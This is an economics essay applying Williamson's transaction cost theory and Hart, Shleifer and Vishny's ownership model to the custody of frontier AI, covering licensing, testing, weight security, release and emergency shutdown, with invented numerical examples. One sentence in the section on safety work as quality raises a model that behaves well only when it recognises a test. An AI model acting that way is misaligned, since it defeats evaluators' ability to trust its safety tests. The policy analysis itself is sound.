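Williamson's favourite example of a costly changeover is the QWERTY keyboard. Even if someone designs a better layout, people already own QWERTY keyboards and typists are trained on them, so it may be sensible to keep the old layout until the equipment needs replacing anyway. *The New Institutional Economics* (Williamson, 2000) describes the criterion as a reminder that "it is impossible to do better than one's best".

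Williamson applied the same reasoning to regulatory capture. Early regulators may not have foreseen it, but it has happened often enough that anyone designing an agency should now allow for it. Suppose a licensing agency saves 10 units a year for three years, until the industry captures it, and then costs 2 units a year for another ten. It still saves 10 units overall. Closing it after three years would save more, but if its supporters would always block that, he sees "no occasion for regret" in having set it up.

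He justifies the presumption on the grounds that an existing arrangement has survived competition with others and deserves "at least grudging respect". Critics can rebut it in any of four ways:

- **Unacceptable origins.** The arrangement may come from a corrupt or totalitarian regime, or from a legislature that denied the vote to the people who bear its burdens.
- **Unacceptable tactics.** Its supporters may have kept it going by blocking rivals in ways that bring no wider benefit.
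- **A mistaken calculation.** In the 1960s, American antitrust officials believed that cost savings could never justify a merger if there was any prospect of it increasing market power, and Williamson showed that this was wrong.
- **A convoluted history.** The arrangement may have changed in so many unforeseen ways that nobody can give a rational account of it. Williamson cites a study of the National Security Council, which advises the American president, as a body that grew into something its creators never intended.

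All four could apply to developers' control over frontier AI. People abroad had no say in the laws under which an American company releases a model, although an epidemic would reach them too. A developer might defeat a licensing bill by threatening to move its laboratory overseas. A legislature might count the jobs and tax revenue from a model but leave out the risk to outsiders. A company might have reorganised so often that its directors disagree about who can stop a launch. A successful rebuttal removes the presumption, but critics still need to show that their alternative would do better.

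### Does the criterion protect whatever came first?

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains how an arrangement can last without being good. He starts with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next is two in three, and after a second red it is three in four. The proportions eventually settle at values nobody can predict, and the first few draws affect them most.

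Pierson thinks many institutions develop in a similar way. They are expensive to set up, people learn how to work them, and other organisations adapt to them and expect them to continue. Each of these makes an institution harder to leave as time passes, even if an alternative that nobody chose would have worked better in the long run.

Pierson largely agrees with Williamson on policy. Even if an arrangement arose by historical accident, replacing it isn't worthwhile if that would cost 5 and save 4. But he argues that an arrangement's survival doesn't show that it serves a useful purpose, so explaining why a country has it requires looking at how it began.

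I think that distinction does more damage to the criterion than Pierson's concession suggests, because Williamson based his presumption on survival.

Political institutions seldom face much competition. A regulator has no rival agency waiting to take its customers. Voters find it hard to see how well an agency performs, and harder to trace a bad result to its cause. Politicians also tend to leave distant problems alone. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on "some other guy's problem" that would arrive in 2010. Williamson himself notes, citing the economist Avinash Dixit, that the presumption of efficiency is weaker in politics because selection there is weaker.

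Private custody of frontier AI hasn't been tested much against alternatives either. Developers have competed hard for customers and investors, but they became custodians because they built the models, and no public laboratory or licensed overseer was competing with them for the role. The survival of private custody is therefore little evidence of how well they do it. All that remains of the presumption is that a government should leave developers in charge unless the benefits of a change outweigh its drawbacks.

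### Does counting changeover costs reward entrenchment?

Suppose introducing licensing costs 5 units: 3 for hiring and training evaluators and 2 for fighting lawsuits the developer files to block it. Without the lawsuits, licensing would cost 29 in total and replace the unregulated firm, which costs 30. With them, licensing costs 31 and the unregulated firm stays. The comparison therefore appears to reward the developer for making itself more expensive to replace.

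Williamson's rebuttal for unacceptable tactics covers part of this. If the lawsuits serve only to deter a rival arrangement, the developer loses the benefit of the presumption, but the government would still have to spend the 2 units. A government might reasonably go ahead at a small loss so that other companies don't learn that obstruction works. That is a judgement about future cases, which the analyst should include in the sum.

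Some apparent costs of switching shouldn't be counted. If licensing moves $1 billion of profit from one developer to its rivals, the first developer will fight hard, but society hasn't lost the billion. A government could offer to compensate the losers, but Williamson doubts that this works well in practice, because the losers know that a promise of annual payments from the treasury isn't self-enforcing.

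Pierson's work suggests also counting the cost of waiting, because changing over tends to become more expensive as people adapt to what exists. If introducing licensing would cost 5 today and 12 in a few years, once hospitals and banks have built their systems around unlicensed models, the government should compare changing now with changing later as well as with never changing. Waiting may still be right if the government would learn enough about which rules work.

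### If every cost counts, is everything efficient?

Carl Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, argued that once economists treat transaction costs like any other cost, an externality no longer proves that there is waste. Guido Calabresi (1991), in *The Pointlessness of Pareto*, extended this argument by reasoning that people would already have adopted any better arrangement that was worth the cost of reaching it, so whatever exists is the best that was available. Calling it efficient then gives a policymaker no guidance.

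George Stigler came close to accepting this. Economists had estimated the waste from the American sugar programme, which benefits a narrow group of producers, at about $3 billion. Stigler answered that a country has goals besides national income, and that a government's actions are better evidence of its goals than professors' opinions about what those goals should be. On that view, a programme that legislators keep renewing can hardly be a mistake.

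Williamson agreed with Stigler that pointing to a loss doesn't settle the matter, but he thought the sugar programme's history of errors and convoluted politics, as told by the economist Anne Krueger, might be a reason not to call it efficient. His criterion also differs from Calabresi's argument because it depends on whether anyone can describe a better arrangement now, so the result can change as people invent new ones. If someone works out a cheaper way to review models, which cuts compliance costs from 4 to 2, the licensed firm's total falls to 24. Even with a changeover cost of 5, it now beats the unregulated firm, which met the criterion the day before.

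The objection holds against analysts who infer costs from outcomes, as the Fraser Institute did when it treated missing markets as a success. Such an inference explains nothing without a separate estimate of the cost. Williamson admits in *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988) that reasoning about transaction costs began as a tautology, and by 2000 he was asking every theory of institutions for predictions that data could refute. An analyst who follows that advice would use how well insurers can observe a developer's conduct to predict which AI risks they will cover, then check the prediction against actual coverage.

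### What exists when AI changes within months

The presumption favours the existing arrangement, but in frontier AI it is hard to say what that is. Williamson (2000) distinguishes parts of society by how quickly they change. Customs take centuries or longer to change. Constitutions, property law and other formal rules take decades or more, except when a war or financial crisis forces sudden change. Organisations and contracts come up for review every one to ten years, often when a contract ends or equipment wears out. Several generations of AI models can be released in that time.

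An arrangement that deserved the presumption for one generation of models can lose it for the next. The current legal position, in which the developer decides and a few statutes limit it, has changed slowly. But Williamson matches arrangements to particular jobs, and the job has changed a good deal. A company's good decisions about releasing a chatbot that wrote poor essays are little evidence of how it would decide about a model that can hack a bank. If the newer model doubles every risk of catastrophe in the invented example, the unregulated firm's loss rises to 60 and the licensed firm's to 46, or 51 with the changeover included.

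Rapid change also weakens the case for new rules, because they go out of date too. Licensing saves 4 units per generation and costs 5 to introduce. If the rules last for two generations, licensing costs 57, against 60 for the unregulated firm. If the legislature has to rewrite them for every generation, at a cost of 5 each time, licensing costs 62 and isn't worth having. A statute that lets an agency update its tests without going back to the legislature would therefore do better than one that lists the tests, though it also gives a captured agency more discretion to misuse.

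Crises give governments a chance to change formal rules quickly, but Williamson observes that governments often use that chance poorly, partly because they understand institutions so badly. A legislature would do better to compare custodians before an AI disaster than in the week after one, when it will have little information and the public will be very angry.

His point about replacing equipment suggests that, in calmer times, the best time to change the custodian is before a developer has committed its money and computers to a training run, because a change halfway through would cost more. A new licensing rule could take effect with the next run, unless the model already in training is the dangerous one.

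## Matching safety tasks to firms, contracts or public agencies by transaction cost

A government that changes the custodian of frontier AI doesn't have to move every decision at once. Testing a model and switching it off in an emergency are different jobs, and an organisation may do one well and the other badly. Williamson spent much of his career working out which jobs suit which organisations. He started from Coase, who asked in 1937 why a company makes some things itself and buys others. Coase's answer was that buying involves transaction costs, which a company can sometimes avoid by giving orders instead of bargaining.

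In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) described his method. An analyst works out how transactions differ and how ways of organising them differ, predicts which will go together, and checks the predictions against evidence. A transaction here is any handover of goods, work or information, such as a laboratory testing a model for its developer.

### How tasks differ

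The simplest transactions need almost no organisation. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) gives the example of standard screws, which a buyer can get from many suppliers without caring who they are. The parties' identities begin to matter when one side makes an investment that would lose value outside the relationship, a condition economists call asset specificity.

Suppose ten companies compete to test a developer's models, and the winner spends six months learning the developer's internal tools. That knowledge is worth little anywhere else, and the developer would lose months by replacing the tester. Williamson calls this change from many bidders to two parties who depend on each other the "Fundamental Transformation". The tester can now raise its fee, and the developer can hint that a harsh report would end the contract.

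Dependence can do harm only because people cannot foresee everything a complex contract should cover. For example, a contract might give the tester access to "the final model", and the developer might then change the model a week before launch. With a billion-dollar launch at stake, the developer may insist on the letter of the contract and refuse a second round of tests. A court would take months to decide what "final" meant, and the judge would know less about the subject than either side.

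Frequent transactions can favour either in-house work or contracts. A company can spread the cost of a specialist department over many transactions, which favours doing the work in-house. But frequent dealings also give an outside supplier a reputation to protect, which makes contracts safer.

### How organisations differ

Tadelis and Williamson treat adaptation to change as the main problem that organisations solve, and they distinguish two kinds. In the first, which Friedrich Hayek admired in markets, people adjust without anyone directing them. When petrol prices rose sharply in 2008, for example, carmakers shifted investment towards vehicles that used other fuels. The second kind, which interested the management theorist Chester Barnard more, requires many people to change together, on purpose. Boeing relied on outside suppliers to an unprecedented extent for its 787 airliner, and by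 late 2007 some were too busy with their own problems to attend to Boeing's. This caused serious delays, which eased after Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009.

Forms of organisation also differ in how strongly they reward people for results, how closely they supervise them and who settles their disputes.

| Form | Reward for results | Supervision | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
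| One-off purchase | Strong, because the seller keeps what it saves | Little | Courts |
| Long-term contract | Fairly strong | Audits, shared information and penalties for breach | Often an arbitrator, then courts |
| Single firm | Weaker, because most staff earn salaries | Managers | Managers |
| Regulated firm | Weaker than in an unregulated firm | Managers and a public agency | The agency, with appeal to courts |
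| Public bureau | Weakest | Extensive rules and procedures | Mostly the bureau's own procedures |

A public bureau is a government agency whose own employees do the job.

In 1991 Williamson plotted how the costs of each arrangement change as investments become more specific. One-off purchases are cheapest when investments are general, but their costs rise fastest. Firms are expensive to run even when investments are general, but specificity adds little to their costs. Long-term contracts fall in between.

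In an invented example, a tester that lost a developer as a customer would have to write off *k* months of work. One-off purchases cost 2 + 6*k* units, a long-term contract costs 5 + 3*k*, and an in-house team costs 11 + *k*.

| Months written off | One-off purchases | Long-term contract | In-house team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 26 | 17 | 15 |

One-off purchases are cheapest below one month, and the in-house team is cheapest above three. These figures cover only the costs the two sides incur in dealing with each other. An in-house team is easy to overrule, and if that adds 5 units of expected harm to outsiders, its total at four months rises from 15 to 20 and the long-term contract becomes the better choice. Williamson developed the method for dealings between companies, which bear most of the consequences themselves, so anyone using it for frontier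 AI has to add outsiders' losses separately.

Williamson argued that a large organisation can't have every advantage at once through selective intervention, which means leaving its parts alone except when intervening would help. Suppose a government buys an AI developer and promises to let the managers keep a share of the profits and run things as before, except in emergencies. The managers no longer own the equipment, so they gain by overworking it and skimping on maintenance. The government now controls the accounts and can shrink the managers' share by charging the company for overheads. Each side expects the other to take advantage in this way and asks for rules to prevent it, so the government ends up with weaker incentives and more paperwork, whatever it promised.

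### Why an embassy might suit a public bureau

Many people believe public bureaucracies are inefficient, yet governments everywhere use them. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, Williamson tried to explain why governments do so. He focused on what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called sovereign transactions, with foreign affairs as his main example, and argued that a public bureau could be the most efficient way to handle them.

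If a president hired a private company to run the country's embassies for a fixed annual fee, the company would keep whatever it didn't spend, so it might dismiss experienced diplomats whose reports the president can't easily judge. In a crisis, when the president could not realistically replace it, the company could hold out for a higher fee. It might also soften a message to a government that was about to become its client. The president could hardly go to court over a message delivered half-heartedly, and a trial would reveal secrets.

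Williamson called the quality at risk here probity, meaning loyalty and rectitude in carrying out the task. It matters most where a breach could endanger the whole state and no contract can specify loyal conduct. Overspending is a lesser worry in foreign affairs, so an organisation that controls costs poorly may still be the right one.

A bureau protects probity through features that critics usually count as faults. Officials gain little by cutting corners, because their pay barely depends on results. Job security encourages them to learn skills that only the foreign service needs, and lets them give unwelcome advice. Procedures leave a record of who did what. Strict regulation could impose similar features on the private company, but it would also remove the strong incentives that were the reason for hiring a company.

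Williamson nevertheless described the public bureau as the "last resort", to use only after one-off purchases, long-term contracts, firms and regulation have all done worse. A bureau's weak incentives and heavy procedure are serious drawbacks, justified only in especially difficult transactions, so he warned against overusing bureaus. A government that ran its own bakeries, for example, would accept these drawbacks to secure loyalty that baking doesn't require.

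Probity is a less complete guide when the job is to check on other people. Da Veiga and Major, in *Governance as integrity* (2019), used the history of internal oversight at the United Nations to criticise Williamson's framework, considering independence as well as probity. The loyalty an ambassador owes his government would make an auditor useless if she gave it to the managers she audits. A public tester of AI models would have the same difficulty if its minister wanted a national developer to succeed. It would need the integrity Williamson described and some protection from its superiors.

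### Five safety tasks

The next table applies Williamson's reasoning to five frontier AI tasks. The matches are an application of his theory and not published findings.

| Task | Main hazard | Candidate forms | Suggested match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | A tester that depends on the developer's fees may go easy on it | In-house team, contractor, licensed private overseer, public laboratory | Contractors with guaranteed access for most tests, and a public laboratory for tests that require weapons secrets |
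| Securing model weights | Protection has to change whenever the developer's systems or the attackers' methods do | Security contractor, developer, public bureau | The developer's own staff, under public standards and inspection |
| Release decisions | Outsiders bear much of the harm, and nobody can list in advance every result that should stop a launch | Developer alone, developer with an insurer, regulator, public bureau | The developer for ordinary models, and a regulator that can delay or refuse dangerous ones |
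| Incident disclosure | The developer may be the only one who knows, and reporting harms its business | Voluntary agreement, legal duty to report, public investigators | A legal duty with penalties, and a small public office to receive reports |
| Emergency shutdown | Hours matter, and the developer may hesitate | Developer, contract with the data centre's owner, public bureau | The developer operates the switch, and a public official can order its use |

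Some capability tests work on any developer's model, such as a set of questions that measures whether a model can write malicious software. Companies that write such tests can sell them widely and don't depend on one customer, so the case for contracts is good if the developer can't choose the most lenient tester. To prevent that, a shared fund could pay the testers and a lottery could assign them. A licensed private overseer might also do the job, and the policy writer Dean Ball has made a transaction-cost case for such bodies.

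Public money alone wouldn't prevent leniency. Defence procurement already relies on elaborate long-term contracts, and Williamson observed that the shared interests of the agency and its supplier sometimes compromise these contracts. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon is closer to his example of foreign affairs. The tester has to know secrets that a government wouldn't give to a contractor with several clients, and no court could safely hear a dispute about them.

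**Securing the weights** resembles Boeing's problem. Engineers move the weights among thousands of computers as they train and run a model, and a software change can create a new vulnerability. A contractor that had to negotiate each adjustment would always be behind, and would also need access to the weights. This favours the developer's own security staff, who can act on a manager's order the same afternoon.

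The developer would still spend too little on security if left alone, because a thief who uses the model to attack banks harms people other than the developer. This is why the table includes public standards. A public bureau becomes a stronger candidate if the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, since a private company can't be expected to match its resources. Even then, the bureau might only warn the developer and test its defences, while the developer continues to do the daily work.

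**Release decisions** fit transaction cost theory least well. Williamson included undisclosed health and safety hazards among the reasons for moving to more elaborate arrangements, which strengthens the case for a regulator. But his method leaves out people who never deal with the developer, and the case for giving someone outside the firm a veto depends mostly on how much those people could lose.

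Williamson's ordering still helps in choosing between a regulator and a bureau that would make the whole decision itself. The developer's staff know most about the model, and either body would need their cooperation. Regulation keeps them in a company with strong reasons to build something useful, so by his reasoning a government should try regulation first. The case for a bureau would be stronger if there were evidence that developers repeatedly hid test results from the regulator, and if officials would find out more by running the tests themselves.

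**Incident disclosure** requires developers to tell the truth when it hurts them. Williamson pointed out that courts make witnesses swear an oath and back it with penalties for perjury, because an oath doesn't enforce itself. A voluntary promise by developers to report dangerous incidents doesn't enforce itself either. The frequency of reports also matters, because an office that receives them every week can afford specialists and will notice when one company reports suspiciously little.

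**Emergency shutdown** may justify a special organisation even though it should rarely be needed. On Williamson's reasoning, rarity is normally a reason not to create one, but the damage a single event can cause also matters. Suppose a standing shutdown unit costs $10 million a year and is needed once in 20 years, when it prevents $1 billion of damage. After subtracting its own cost, the unit saves $800 million over the period.

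An emergency shutdown has to happen quickly, which rules out most alternatives to letting a public official order it. A contract might require the data centre's owner to cut the power when a model behaves dangerously, but the owner and the developer could disagree about whether it had, and the courts couldn't settle that in time. The official has to be able to give the order before the dispute is resolved. The official also has to be honest, since a rival developer would gain a great deal from one willing to invent an emergency. So the official should have a secure job, no stake in any developer and a duty to record the reasons for each order, and a court should be able to review the order afterwards.

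### More than one custodian

If the matches in the table are right, no single body should be responsible for all five tasks. A developer could keep control of its own security while losing the final decision on dangerous releases, and a state could order a shutdown without owning a laboratory. Williamson's presumption in favour of existing arrangements would also apply to each task separately. A government might find that introducing a disclosure law was worth the cost but taking over security wasn't.

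Dividing the work creates new transactions, though. Suppose a contractor finds on a Friday that a released model can disable hospital equipment. The regulator reads the report on Monday and asks for more tests, and the official who can order a shutdown waits for the regulator. If assigning the tasks separately saves 10 units of cost but handovers like these add 12, a single custodian would do better, even if it were not the best choice for any single task.

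The same logic suggests giving closely connected tasks to one organization and separating those that need little coordination. Security and shutdown require knowing at all times where the weights are, which is why in the table the developer keeps the physical switch. A test that takes several weeks before launch is easier to assign to another organization.

### The costs of authority

Williamson often treated authority as a remedy for cheating. Two companies that would exploit each other can merge, and a manager then settles their disputes. In *The function of authority in transaction cost economics* (1987), the economist Gregory Dow objected that the manager can cheat too, and that Williamson had left out the resulting losses.

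In frontier AI, the harm from misused authority could be large. A chief executive might overrule the safety team to meet a launch date and tell the directors that the team had agreed. A minister who can order a shutdown might threaten to use that power against a developer that refused to help with surveillance. An analyst who counts the disputes that authority prevents but not these abuses will assign too many safety tasks to whoever can issue orders.

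Williamson (1987) replied to Dow in *Transaction cost economics*, published in the same journal later that year. Williamson's other work counts some of the costs of hierarchy, so Dow's objection doesn't show that he ignored what goes wrong inside organisations. He says that every move from contracts to firms, and from firms to bureaus, adds bureaucratic costs. He also describes internal politicking and argues that owners can't be trusted to intervene only when it helps. But weak effort and paperwork would be a problem even under honest leaders, and they are a poor measure of the harm a dishonest leader could do.

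The omission matters more when the authority is a state because, as Barker pointed out, a state leaves people few alternatives. A developer that receives an unjust shutdown order can't easily choose another government.

The estimate for each task should include the expected harm from abuse. For example, if a public power to order shutdowns would prevent 6 units of expected harm but its abuse would cause 8, the power isn't worth having in that form. If court review cut the harm from abuse to 3 units but added 1 unit through caution and delay, the power would prevent a net 2 units of harm.

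### Why the efficient form should appear

Dow also objected that showing an arrangement to be efficient doesn't explain how it came about. Someone has to choose it, or some process has to eliminate the alternatives.

Williamson relied mainly on competition to sort better forms of organisation from worse. In a 1985 book, he expected this to happen over five to ten years, as badly organised companies lost money to better organised ones. He also thought people had enough foresight to notice hazards and plan for them. Both arguments are fairly convincing for a company deciding whether to make its own gearboxes, because it bears the losses from its mistakes and can see what its rivals do.

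The arguments from competition and foresight are less convincing for frontier AI, where outsiders would bear much of the harm from a disaster. A developer can grow quickly with weak safety testing as long as nothing goes wrong, so competition may favour cheaper testing over safer testing. Foresight helps only if the people who foresee a hazard also have a reason to care about it.

Dow's objection is a bigger problem for explaining arrangements than for recommending them. A legislator can use the five-task table to draft a law without believing that good arrangements appear by themselves, because the law would create the arrangement. But she still has to ask whether the politicians whose votes the law needs would gain from it, and Williamson's theory of matching offers little help with that question.

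### Measuring transaction costs

Published accounts do not list the cost of distrust. Williamson insisted in his Nobel lecture that transaction costs matter to a comparison only if they differ between the arrangements. If a thorough safety test costs $3 million whoever runs it, that cost does not help decide who should run it.

Researchers usually measure the features that should cause transaction costs, such as how specialised a supplier's equipment is, rather than the costs themselves. They then check whether companies choose the arrangement the theory predicts. By 2000, Williamson had counted more than 500 published studies and called the results broadly favourable. Researchers regularly found that companies used more elaborate arrangements where the parties depended more on each other and faced more disruption.

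That record is less reassuring for public tasks. Dagdeviren and Robertson applied the theory to the choice between public and private provision of water and sanitation, and found "very little" validity, past or present, in Williamson's claim of empirical success. Water companies serve households that can't go elsewhere, and poor sanitation spreads disease to people who aren't customers. Frontier AI is closer to sanitation than to buying car parts in both respects. Most of the favourable studies also examine only what companies chose, which is weak evidence of what would have been best for everyone else.

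Some of the features that matter for AI safety tasks can still be measured. A regulator could replace a developer's outside testers and record how long the new ones took to reproduce the old results. It could also count how often developers altered a model after testing ended, and time a practice shutdown from the first alarm until the last computer was off. If new testers needed only a few days to catch up, the work would not be very specific to one developer, and a developer that insisted on doing all its own testing would need another justification.

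## Ownership when safety cannot be fully written into a contract

Williamson explained why contracts break down when two parties depend on each other and something unexpected happens, but he said less about how ownership changes what people put effort into beforehand. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) took up that question in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studying when a government should use its own employees to run taxpayer-funded services, such as prisons, schools and the police, and when it should pay a private company instead.

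### Who decides what the contract leaves out

An incomplete contract cannot specify what to do in every case that matters. A government that hires a company to run a prison can specify how many meals the company must serve, but it can't list every possible fight between prisoners and how the guards should respond. Economists call the right to decide what the contract leaves open a residual control right, and the owner holds it.

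Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, points out that ownership would not matter if contracts were complete. A government could get everything it wanted from a private prison or electricity company by specifying it in the contract, and would gain nothing by nationalising the company.

A dispute over military AI shows why these rights matter. When the Pentagon awarded the developer Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, it accepted the company's limits on how it could use the models, according to the University of Oxford. In January 2026 a Pentagon memorandum called for a clause permitting "any lawful use" in all contracts, and the two sides fell out. The defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to the legal website Lawfare. Tillipman (2026) notes in *What Rights Do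 AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* that OpenAI's published terms allow any lawful use. But OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and controls the safety systems around them, which may restrict the Pentagon more than the clauses Anthropic wanted. A customer without its own copy of the model must accept the owner's decisions about anything the contract doesn't mention.

### Two kinds of effort

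In the 1997 model, a government and a manager sign a long-term contract for a basic service at a fixed price. The manager can then put effort *e* into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, and effort *i* into raising quality. With everything measured in money, the benefit to society, B, and the manager's running cost, C, are:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. The manager's effort to cut costs, e, saves c(e) but reduces the value of quality to society by b(e). His effort to improve quality, i, adds value β(i), net of the cost of providing the improvement. He also bears the cost of his own effort, e + i.

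Both sides can see these amounts, but neither could prove them to a court, so payments and penalties under the contract can't depend on them. The contract is also vague enough that neither kind of change breaches it. For example, a prison company may be able to replace experienced guards with cheaper ones without breaking its contract.

Someone who counted everybody's gains and losses would choose the efforts that maximise c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. That means continuing with each kind of effort until the last dollar of it brings in exactly one dollar of benefit. Hart and colleagues call this the first best:

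c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

The prime mark stands for the effect of a little more effort, so c′(e) is the extra saving.

If the manager owns the prison, he can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving. Raising quality is different, because the government won't pay extra until the two sides agree on a new price. Hart and colleagues assume they split the gain equally. The private owner therefore works until:

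c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The private owner ignores the lost quality, b(e), so he cuts costs too far. He also improves quality too little, because he gets only half of what an improvement is worth.

If the government owns the prison, the manager is an employee and needs permission for either kind of change. The two sides bargain over the saving minus the harm, so he gains nothing by proposing a cut that does more harm than good. But his reward is smaller, because the government can replace him and carry out part of his ideas without him. Hart and colleagues write λ for the share of the gains that depends on keeping him. It is 0 if anyone could take over and 1 if nobody could. He receives half of that share, and works until:

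(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

A public manager therefore puts too little effort into both tasks. He does less to improve quality than a private owner would, unless λ is 1. Hart and colleagues prove that private ownership always brings lower costs, while quality may be higher or lower. The fixed price determines how the two sides split the total but doesn't affect either kind of effort, so paying a contractor more doesn't make him more careful.

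### A worked example

In an invented example, effort *e* saves 2√e and reduces quality by θ times that amount, so θ is the harm done by each dollar of saving. Effort *i* adds 2√i of quality, and λ is 0.5. Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows faster as effort increases, which is not true here. Their conditions still identify the best choices, because the saving minus the harm has diminishing returns whenever θ is below 1.

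The private owner puts 1 unit of effort into cutting costs, which saves 2 and destroys 2θ, so society gains 1 − 2θ after subtracting his effort. He also puts 0.25 units into quality, which adds 1, a net gain of 0.75. The total net gain is 1.75 − 2θ.

The public manager receives a quarter of any gain. He puts 0.0625 × (1 − θ)² into cutting costs, for a net gain of 0.4375 × (1 − θ)². He puts 0.0625 into quality, for a net gain of 0.4375. The total net gain is 0.4375 × (1 + (1 − θ)²).

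| θ | First best | Private ownership | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.750 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 1.250 | 0.750 | 0.547 |
| 0.8 | 1.040 | 0.150 | 0.455 |

Public ownership is better overall when θ is above about 0.63, but private ownership gives higher quality only when θ is below about 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.63, the private owner delivers a worse service, but his savings outweigh the lost quality. Someone who cared only about safety would therefore choose public ownership at a much lower θ than someone who also counted the savings.

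### What they concluded about prisons

In the 1990s, American private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public ones, mainly because they paid their guards less. Some contracts relied on the American Correctional Association's 463 accreditation standards for adult prisons. The food standards were fairly exact, but many others required a prison to have a written policy without specifying its contents. The standards also left companies much freedom over whom they hired and when guards could use force.

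Hart and colleagues describe how a company called ESMOR won a contract to detain immigrants in New Jersey, partly by planning to pay lower wages than a rival bidder. The contract specified the types of worker ESMOR should hire, but it turned out to allow people who had guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also violated the terms on training, and the government did little about it. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

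A Tennessee study compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators rated all three highly and thought differences in reporting might explain the gap.

From this evidence, Hart and colleagues judged that the harm from cutting costs might be about as large as the savings, and that there was little room to improve quality. In the example, that means a θ close to 1 and a small gain from *i*. They concluded that there was a plausible theoretical case against private prisons, strongest for maximum-security prisons, where guards rely most on the threat of force. They had no large studies of cost or quality, so their conclusion depends on a few cases and their own judgment of how large the harm is.

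### Safety work as quality

At an AI developer, "quality" can stand for safety work that outsiders can't verify, and "cost cutting" for anything that makes a launch cheaper or quicker at the expense of that work. Suppose a developer changes its model a week before launch and refuses a second round of tests, which would have cost $20 million in delay. If skipping the tests adds $18 million of expected harm, θ, the ratio of added harm to savings, is 0.9. If the model only translates menus and the added harm is $1 million, θ is 0.05.

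θ counts only harm that rules and contracts can't prevent. If a law required developers to repeat the tests after any late change, and an inspector could check that they had done so, skipping them would no longer be an option that the law left open. Better measurement of safety therefore strengthens the case for private ownership. Hart and colleagues recommend private companies for designing weapons, because governments can require a weapon to meet exact performance standards and because innovation matters so much. An AI model resembles a weapon in its need for innovation. Exact standards are harder to set if a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

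Current AI rules leave gaps like those in the prison standards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, a duty that depends on a single definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute reports that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and thinks uncertainty over the duty's scope may be part of the reason. When a rule is unclear, the developer decides first what it covers.

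An independent laboratory could help estimate θ by repeating a sample of a developer's safety tests and counting the serious problems the developer missed. A high count, especially after the developer had cut its testing budget, would suggest a high θ. If the laboratory found nothing new and most of the savings came from automating routine tests, θ would probably be lower. Releasing a model's weights raises θ, because the developer can't withdraw the model once somebody finds a problem.

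The 1997 model rules out a θ above 1, where the harm from a cut exceeds the savings, and this is a serious limit for frontier AI. If skipping a $1 million test raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $10 million and θ would be 10. Hart and colleagues say their model can easily accommodate such cases, and Hart's 2003 paper assumes a kind of cost cutting that isn't worth doing at all. In the worked example, a benevolent government would refuse every such cut, so public ownership would still be worth 0.4375 at any θ above 1. Private ownership would be worth −1.25 at a θ of 1.5, and less at higher values of θ.

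### How much the other assumptions matter

The crossing point of 0.63 depends heavily on the invented figures for the public manager and the value of new safety work.

| Change to the example | Public ownership does better above a θ of |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Anyone could replace the public manager (λ = 0) | 0.88 |
| Nobody could replace the public manager (λ = 1) | 0.33 |
| Improvements in quality are worth twice as much | None, up to a θ of 1 |
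| The private owner gets a quarter of the value of improvements, not half | 0.43 |
| The private owner gets none of it | 0.11 |

Few people can build frontier models, so λ might be high in a state laboratory. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes those employees as irreplaceable. If a state laboratory's researchers had as much bargaining power, and civil-service pay rules let them use it, they would have stronger reasons to innovate than the prison warden in the original model.

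λ may also be the wrong way to explain weak effort in the public sector. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects that Hart and colleagues simply assume public managers are easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives to the government's greater readiness to cover its own managers' overspending, which follows from their lack of control rights. A state laboratory that expected a bailout would have little reason to skimp on testing, but it would also have little reason to find cheaper ways of testing.

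The 1997 paper also compares a government employee with a private manager who owns the business. A safety researcher at a large developer owns at most a few shares and needs her managers' approval, so her position is closer to the public employee's. Hart and colleagues accept that a private manager who has to share the rewards with shareholders as well as the government may innovate less. But they expect cost cutting to remain excessive, because owners and managers can divide the savings and ignore the harm to everyone else.

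### Governments that are not benevolent

The basic model compares a self-interested contractor with a government that wants only what is best for society. Applying its results directly to AI policy would favour the state because the model assumes an ideal government, the kind of comparison Demsetz criticised.

Hart and colleagues relax the assumption in two ways, first by supposing that the politician takes bribes. A company that buys a prison can expect half of the surplus it produces, so it will pay a bribe of up to that amount to get the prison at a low price. A warden can lose his post at any time before he signs a contract, so the post is worth nothing to him in advance and he won't pay for it. The corrupt politician therefore always privatises. In the worked example he would do so even at a θ of 0.8, although the two kinds of effort are worth three times as much under public ownership.

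In the second extension, a politician gives public jobs and high wages to people who will vote for him, and so keeps too much in public hands. A legislator might support a state AI laboratory because it would be in her district, and a developer's campaign donations might buy a lenient contract. Hart and colleagues advise reformers to work out which problem is worse in their country. Neither extension covers a government that uses a powerful model against its critics, a danger that could outweigh both.

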